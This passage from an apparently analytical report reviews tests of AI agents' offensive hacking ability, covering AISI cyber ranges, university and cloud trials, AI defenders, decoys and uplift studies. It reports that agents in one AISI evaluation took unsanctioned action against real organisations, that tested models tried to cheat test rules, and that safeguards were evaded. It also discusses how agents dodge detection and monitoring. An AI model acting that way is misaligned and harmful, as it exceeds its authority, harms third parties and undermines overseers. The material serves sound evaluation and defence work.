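The second kind of test is a cyber range, such as The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, an agent has to exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and work out what unfamiliar programs do.

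Agents begin with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether they can break into it. AISI used a simple scaffold with hacking tools. The models therefore had to do more of the work themselves than in the Carnegie Mellon study, where the scaffold turned their plans into commands.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's three successful attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

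AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April. This is weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 also failed to finish Cooling Tower, but completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts.

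In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new results. A newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had now completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was not a new release, and AISI noted that its estimate of the best available capability can change between two versions of the same model.

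Both ranges were easy targets in some respects, because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The designers had also built in a route to the goal. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

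### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's true success rate, the share of attempts it would complete if AISI repeated the test indefinitely. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty by excluding true rates so low that the model would do this well or better less than 2.5 percent of the time, and rates so high that it would do this badly or worse less than 2.5 percent of the time.

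Mythos Preview's April result, 3 completions in 10 attempts, is compatible with any true completion rate from roughly 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would complete three or more of ten attempts only about 2.5 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would complete three or fewer about as rarely.

For a perfect record, only the lower limit matters. A model with true rate *p* completes 12 attempts out of 12 with probability *p*¹², which is 2.5 percent when

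*p* = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

So 12 of 12 is compatible with a true rate of 74 percent or more.

The rise from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 is also weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least this unevenly by chance about 37 percent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence of improvement, though, so it probably was better.

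A small improvement at each step could produce such a rise. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each one right 96.3 percent of the time to finish 30 percent of its attempts, and 98.4 percent of the time to finish 60 percent. Completion rates on long tasks can therefore stay near zero while models gradually improve, then climb quickly.

### Time horizons

A single range is therefore a poor measure of the pace of progress, so AISI uses time horizons, which it calculates from the suite of separate tasks. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert judgement for the rest. It then measures how often a model succeeds on tasks of different lengths.

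The usual way to turn such data into a time horizon is to fit an S-shaped curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One common form is

*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* describes how steeply success declines. Setting *P* to 80 percent gives *t* = *h* × 0.25^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, a model's 80 percent horizon is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon.

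The AISI post focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its example, AISI expects this to be 16 minutes of expert time. Petrov and Volkov estimated a one-hour horizon from Cyber Apocalypse, but for 50 percent success, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If *b* were 1, they would describe almost the same ability.

To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each point in time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged (models that work through a problem at length before answering).

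Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 raises the horizon's growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 39 months at the slower pace and 23 at the faster one.

AISI calls the change an acceleration, but the two estimates cover overlapping periods. The February estimate goes back to late 2024, so it includes most of the year before the November one. Some of the difference may come from fitting the curve to a different set of models, and there were few models to fit. Still, leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering.

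Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5, released only about seven months earlier, was not the best hacking model of its day, so comparing it with Mythos Preview exaggerates how quickly the leading models improved. The difference between the two is still far larger than that explains.

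AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-off, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and measuring a model's horizon requires tasks long enough that the model fails. The horizons of the newest models could be slightly above 12 hours or far above. Few experts had attempted the longest tasks, so the stated lengths of those tasks are also uncertain.

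### Why the token limit matters

In the time-horizon tests, a model may use only 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit keeps results comparable between old and new models, and it makes the newest models fail occasionally. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

An attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's ranges allow 100 million, and models were still making progress when they reached that budget. A run of that length with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2 at the same rate. A criminal who hopes to extort hundreds of thousands of dollars would presumably spend more than that on a promising target.

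The limit can distort the trend as well as the level. AISI found that newer models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed low limit holds them back more than older ones. In a summary of later work, AISI writes that raising the limit changes "how fast the frontier appears to move". The 4.7-month figure is best read as the pace of improvement under a fixed, low limit.

### Kimi K3 and the lag of open-weight models

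All the models discussed so far in this section are closed, but attackers can also run open-weight models, whose use no developer can monitor.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to make it available for download by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts.

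This result is compatible with a true rate from 0.3 to 45 percent, which includes much of the interval for Mythos Preview in April. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts progress made in failed attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. Each task gives the model a flaw and measures how far it gets towards a full exploit, which would let an attacker run any code they like. Kimi K3 never produced a full exploit, while the leading models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. This difference is much too large to be chance, since a model with a true success rate above 9 percent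 would be unlikely to fail all 41 tasks. The test also gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 still scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 can therefore sometimes get through a weakly defended network even though it can't write the hardest kind of exploit. The network result is probably more relevant for attackers who rely on published flaws and stolen passwords.

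The institutes call the assessment preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench. They switched off the safeguards on the US models they compared it with. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing the release dates of open and closed models that perform about equally well. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February, on the separate tasks. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

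The lag depends on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on the separate tasks. But on The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. AISI gives its ranges less weight in this comparison because it has few of them.

The method gives a similar result for Kimi K3. Its average of 17 steps on The Last Ones is closest to Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. The lag was only about three months if measured by the first complete run, which Mythos Preview achieved in April and Kimi K3 in July. ExploitBench suggests a larger gap, since Kimi K3 produced no full exploits.

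A lag in months also implies a gap in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as those the best closed model can handle. The same lag means a wider gap when progress is faster. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models released before April's jump, and AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

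Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although the extra runs only help against targets that V4-Pro can sometimes succeed against.

### Zero Energy

In 2026, agents in one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October, AISI published an update on recent changes to its test security.

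The designers of The Last Ones had made sure a solution existed, a weakness it shared with CTF puzzles and the replayed breaches. AISI later built harder ranges, and described the hardest so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit an attack path by itself in a network where nobody has planted one.

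Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the help of SpecterOps, a US security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the network's defences. The network has three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration and research, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated machine. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and its machines run endpoint protection, software that automatically detects and blocks malicious activity.

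The agents started on an attacker's computer that was connected to the network, but they had no account on the network. Their task was to gain administrator control over the Windows machines in its research part. AISI gave them only this objective, so the runs count as unattended operation.

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure only lowers the lower limit for GPT-6 Astra's true success rate from 72 to 62 percent.

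| Range | Model | Runs completed | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May figure | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
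| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The result surprised AISI. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin's headline figure of five hours comes from the fastest of the 12 runs, which cost about $50. The median better indicates what an attacker could expect, though the difference would hardly matter to an attacker at these prices.

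GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the 2.5-million-token limit in the time-horizon tests. Even the fastest run used around 20 million, judging by its cost. Under that limit, the model would almost certainly have failed every time.

Zorz quotes the technical report's account of agents that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Memory of a known exploit accounted for Sonnet 4.5's success on the Equifax copy, but it is a much less plausible explanation for these agents' success because no one had published an attack on this network. The agents may still have relied on published flaws in individual programs, since the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

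### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's safeguards might well stop most people from getting the public model to do what the test version did.

Zero Energy ran endpoint protection but had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, so a team would have had time to notice something. In April, AISI had said that it planned to build ranges with real-time incident response, and some academic ranges include defenders.

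*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, includes tests of evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on them and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra could beat Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but GPT-6 Astra was apparently no better at staying hidden. A range with responders might therefore have shown a smaller difference between the two models.

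AISI also unintentionally gave the agents an advantage. They were supposed to break into the outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected services inside the network without doing so. In effect, they started with an internal foothold, as in The Last Ones. The result is still strong evidence of what the models can do inside a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside.

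Real networks also contain mistakes like this, and attackers look for them, but the mistake means that the models were tested on a hardened network with an accidental hole in it. Retesting the same models with the router repaired would show how much the hole contributed to the results.

Any test without a planted route is open to this problem. In The Last Ones, AISI knows the intended path, so it can tell when an agent has left it. Zero Energy has no intended path, so it is harder to tell a real weakness in the company's defences from a flaw in the simulation. Agents do look for shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an earlier AISI study tried to get around the rules of its cyber tests.

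AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. This may have affected the results, since the agents' goal was to obtain an administrator's credentials.

Other differences from real networks could make a real attack harder or easier. Zero Energy is small, with no cloud services, no employees and no forgotten old systems. A larger network would take longer to explore, and a cloud provider's security tools might hinder the attack. But employees can be tricked into giving up their passwords, and old systems are often the easiest way in. AISI notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could also have improved the results.

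The 23 successful runs are good evidence of how reliably these models beat Zero Energy, but Zero Energy is only one hardened network. Even if it had been chosen at random, beating one network would be compatible with the models being able to beat as few as 2.5 percent of such networks.

Irregular's results suggest this caution is warranted. Its tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not that it could successfully attack "fully hardened" ones. AISI and Irregular used different targets, and "hardened" has no standard meaning, so both findings can be true. Irregular's targets may have had better defences, or no equivalent of the misconfigured router.

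The two evaluations also show how an easy test can hide progress. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, a gain of only six points. On Zero Energy, however, the newer model succeeded every time and the older one never did.

Constantin reports that AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI applies that label to a model that meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. The results are mainly evidence that the models meet the second condition, because Zero Energy was a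 single simulated system.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as AISI's results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. It advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

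The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's design, so it is not an outside judge of the test. But its advice would be sensible even if the range had held. A week earlier, it had reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses in those attacks were "new or novel". The attackers combined widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

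The attacks the NCSC was seeing were thus much less sophisticated than those on Zero Energy. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, an open-weight model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities would appear between about March and June 2027.

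## Tests on live and defended networks

Zero Energy's defences were all automatic, and no one investigated their alerts. Other researchers have put agents on networks that people were using, set defenders against the agents, or had people attempt the same tasks.

### Professionals and agents on a university network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. All participants received an ordinary student's account. Each professional earned a flat $2,000 and could do up to ten hours of active work over four days. Some agents ran longer, but the researchers counted only their first ten hours. Participants earned points for the severity of each flaw and for the skill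 it took to find and exploit it.

The researchers had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. In this scaffold, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate component checks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a combination of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models for supervision and Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work.

| Participant | Rank of 15 | Reports | Valid | Score |
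|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3rd | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11th | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14th | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15th | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on technical difficulty or the number of valid findings. But the researchers ran each version only once, and the ranking might have been quite different in a second run.

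The agents' reports were wrong much more often than the professionals'. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid, compared with 15 of ARTEMIS's 22. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces, and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found using a graphical interface. But both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

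The paper's abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS, against $60 for a professional. The $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh, while the mixed version came second and cost $59 an hour. Cost per valid finding is a more useful comparison. Over ten hours, the mixed version spent about $590 on nine valid findings, or $66 each, and the GPT-5 version about $182 on six, or $30 each. Ten professionals at $60 an hour would have cost at most $6,000 for their 69 valid findings, or $87 each. The agents were cheaper by this measure, but it leaves out the staff who watched them and the time spent rejecting false positives.

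A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. The researchers saw no unsafe activity that required them to step in. This was a loose form of supervised operation, since people did not direct the agents' steps. However, the IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The study is therefore good evidence of how well agents find flaws on a real network, but not of whether they could do so unnoticed.

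Incalmo, the scaffold that had helped models reach at least one goal in nine of ten simulated networks at Carnegie Mellon, stalled while exploring the university network and found nothing. Scores on CTF tasks were also a poor guide to performance there. GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of a collection of these tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, but on the university network it came seventh with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent.

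Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, but ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and did not refuse. The software around a model can evidently affect whether it refuses.

Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. With hints, it found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it could exploit flaws it had trouble noticing. All these models date from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

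### AISI's test of its own cloud systems

AISI has tested agents on a copy of its own research platform. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the copy held no real data but had the same detection systems as the original. For the two-week test, staff assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or credentials.

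In the tests, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent attacked a running copy of it, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each of its actions. The autonomous agent and the supervised model both found a previously unknown weakness that let an ordinary user access other users' data. Exploiting it took five steps, and one model found the whole attack for less than £150 in tokens.

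The code review produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. It was the easiest method to start but became the most labour-intensive, because senior engineers spent so much time sorting the reports.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Whether an organisation notices such an agent may depend on which product it bought. AISI doesn't say how far the agent had got when the alerts came, so it is unclear whether a security team could have stopped the five-step attack.

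AISI's *Incident Report* describes an accident that provides some evidence of how long it takes to detect and stop agents. In 10 of an evaluation's 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, beginning on 25 July 2026. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Some of the activity had by then gone unnoticed for up to three days, partly because nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran.

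In June 2026, the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described trials in government departments, where teams used AI to scan code that the government had already made public. Across nine organisations, they reported 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

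Some of the findings were already known, and some were harmless because of other protections. The teams did not attack any live networks, so the trials show that AI can find flaws in code cheaply but do not show that it can break into a defended department.

### After the first break-in

Two groups of Chinese researchers have measured how often agents can use one compromised machine to break into others. Both used simulated networks, which allowed many more attempts than live networks would.

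*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on two kinds of task. In the first, the agents received only the address of a web application and had to find and exploit its flaws. The test covered 110 flaws in 15 real applications. In the second, the agents had to spread through eight company-like networks totalling 156 machines, 113 of which were decoys that played no part in the planned attack. Some of the networks had antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity.

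| Model | Web flaws exploited | Progress through networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

These are averages over three attempts. Opus 4.7's result in the networks leaves out 12 runs in which it refused to continue. With detailed hints, GPT-5.5's rates rose to 33.0 and 46.3 percent.

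In the web applications, agents failed mainly because they never reached the flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the flaws that were two interactions from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those six away. Across three attempts, it found 31 different flaws (28.2 percent of the total), but only 17 of them more than once, so an attacker can find more flaws by running the agent again.

Inside the networks, agents spent many steps on machines with no weakness. In one failed attack, they took over a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have opened the next system. Liu and colleagues limited each task to two hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the time limit rather than the agents' ability.

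In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that automatically assembles networks from programs with known flaws. They kept the 1,148 of 1,840 networks that an AI agent with instructions for each flaw could get all the way through. Each network has three layers, and an agent must compromise a machine in one layer to reach the next. The models tested had one hour per network, with different amounts of information.

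| Model | Address and goal only | With a network map | With flaws and credentials too | First machine, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% | 73.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% | 44.3% |

The first three columns of results give the share of runs that got through all three layers. Knowing the layout helped only a little, while knowing which flaws to use raised success rates by a factor of about three or more. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to stop early, and refusals counted as failures, so its last place may reflect its willingness to continue as much as its skill.

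Jiang and colleagues emphasise a "sustained-compromise gap": depending on the model, 24.5 to 47.0 percent of the runs that compromised the first machine didn't complete the attack. Even so, their figures suggest that getting into a network is harder than moving through it. Kimi K3 compromised the first machine in 73.8 percent of runs and the second in 64.2 percent, so it succeeded at the second step in 87 percent of the runs that reached it (64.2 ÷ 73.8). It succeeded at the third step at the same rate. The other models also did better, on average, at each later step than at the first.

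Most of the gap therefore comes from agents having to succeed several times in a row. Selection probably explains part of the pattern, because a model that refuses or gives up early never reaches the later steps. Still, the results give little reason to think that agents are especially bad at moving between machines, at least when they know which flaws to use.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, going from about 7 visible machines to about 50 lowered the agents' success rate by roughly 10 percentage points but increased the median number of actions by 51 to 74 percent. These networks had no defenders, so the extra actions only took more time. On a monitored network, each extra action would be another chance to be noticed.

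### Networks with AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour for each attack. Without defenders, it captured all six flags on a six-machine network modelled on Equifax's and 20 of 30 on a larger company network.

A single defender on one machine hardly helped. The attacker still captured four of the six flags on one network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the other, because it could use the same flaw on a neighbouring machine. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network. One agent controlling all the machines did as well as a separate agent on each, and cost as little as $1.31.

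The defenders had large advantages, however. They had administrator rights, and in many of these sessions they won by blocking nearly all traffic. On the larger network, this made every server unreachable. A real company can't keep its website offline for long to defend it, so a fair test would also measure whether customers and employees could still use the network.

Results on a more realistic company network were mixed. A defender running Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 percent. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster but responded poorly. It failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out, and the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

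Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company that sells AI tools, and the smaller model, alias2-mini, is the company's own. In the paper's summary figures, the attacker's success on the larger network falls from 100 percent to zero, but in the detailed results it starts at 20 of 30. In those results, the paper also credits a defender with stopping 33 percent of the flags in a session where the attacker captured as many as it did with no defender.

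### Decoys

Defenders can also plant fake systems, files or passwords that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. In Liu and colleagues' networks, agents repeatedly triggered such decoys and left warnings in the logs, though the paper doesn't report how often. Agents handled antivirus software better. When it removed one of their tools, they could alter the tool and regain access.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of a decoy from the effect of fixing the flaw beside it. He gave a small language model 20 attempts at a test system that leaked a real access key, and the model stole the protected records every time. After he removed the leak, it failed in all 20 attempts. He then put a fake key where the real one had been. The model again stole nothing, but it used the fake key in 19 of 20 attempts, and doing so identified it and cut off its access.

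All of the prevention came from the fix, and the decoy added detection. The decoy's position also mattered. In two earlier sessions with another small model, decoys placed beside a real leak caught nothing because the agent went straight for the leak. Decoys can also catch agents doing legitimate work. In a later test, one such AI agent picked up the fake key, although it already had a valid one, and lost its access.

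Stronger models might avoid such traps, particularly if operators prepare the models for them. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an agent identified decoy systems correctly in 97 percent of cases when it knew which clues to look for, and in 19 percent when it didn't. But recognising a trap may not be enough to avoid it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

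### What noise costs an attacker

If each suspicious action has a 1 percent chance of making someone investigate, an intruder who takes 50 of them has about a 61 percent chance of staying unnoticed (0.99⁵⁰), while one who takes 300 has about a 5 percent chance. An agent that tries everything is therefore poorly suited to staying in a well-monitored network for long.

An attacker who is caught can lose more than one target. The victim can close the way in and share the attacker's addresses and tools with other organisations. If the attacker used a zero-day, investigators may find it, and the software's maker can then fix it for everyone. Spies who need long-term access, for example to read a ministry's email for a year, have the most to lose.

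Noise matters much less to an attacker if nobody is monitoring for it, as with AISI's basic alerting system, or if the attack ends before anyone responds. The PaperCut intruders gained control of one network within minutes. Extortionists have to reveal the theft anyway to demand payment, so they only need to stay hidden until they have the data. Attackers with many targets can also fail against most of them and still succeed overall.

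Ranges without defenders are therefore most misleading about spying on well-protected organisations, and are a better guide to mass attacks on organisations that nobody monitors closely.

### Uplift trials

Controlled trials of how much AI helps people hack are still rare. AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly assigned 157 participants to two groups, one with access to leading AI models of the time and one without (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Both groups included novices and people with technical backgrounds, and both attempted three multi-step attacks.

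Most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

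A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them. With completion rates near 50 percent, a difference of up to about 22 percentage points could be due to chance. An increase of 18 points would matter a lot if it were real, so the result does not show that AI gave novices little help.

AI helped novices mostly on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI getting people started, by teaching them the basics or encouraging them to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. By contrast, experienced teams gained most in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, according to SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The RAND trial is better evidence on this point because it assigned AI access at random, whereas the NeuroGrid teams chose whether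 to use it.

Safeguards also affected the RAND results. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Without safeguards, the same models might have helped participants more.

The results went out of date quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Participants had been given a chatbot and up to eight hours, but the agents solved each challenge in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

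Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That is plausible, but the second test had no novices and no comparison group. One agent also had a head start because it built on what another had left behind on the target. A new trial could have novices operate the agents. The researchers also recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks.

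## Whether the tests bear out the reports

Tests of models from the same months make both Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 and Google's report on exploit_agent plausible. They can't confirm that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the first case, or that an agent carried out the break-ins in the second.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who chose the target | Initial access given | Planted route | Defenders' response | Safeguards | Human approval | Failures counted | Reported by |
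|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Operators | No | No | Anthropic banned accounts; victims' response unknown | On, but evaded | Before exploitation, use of passwords and final data theft | Roughly | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek agent, May 2026 | The agent | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | None found after the first instruction | Yes, in one session | Unit 42 |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Unclear | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | None up to initial access | Unknown | Google |
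| Equifax copy, 2025 | Researchers | No | Yes | None | On | None | Yes | Singer and colleagues |
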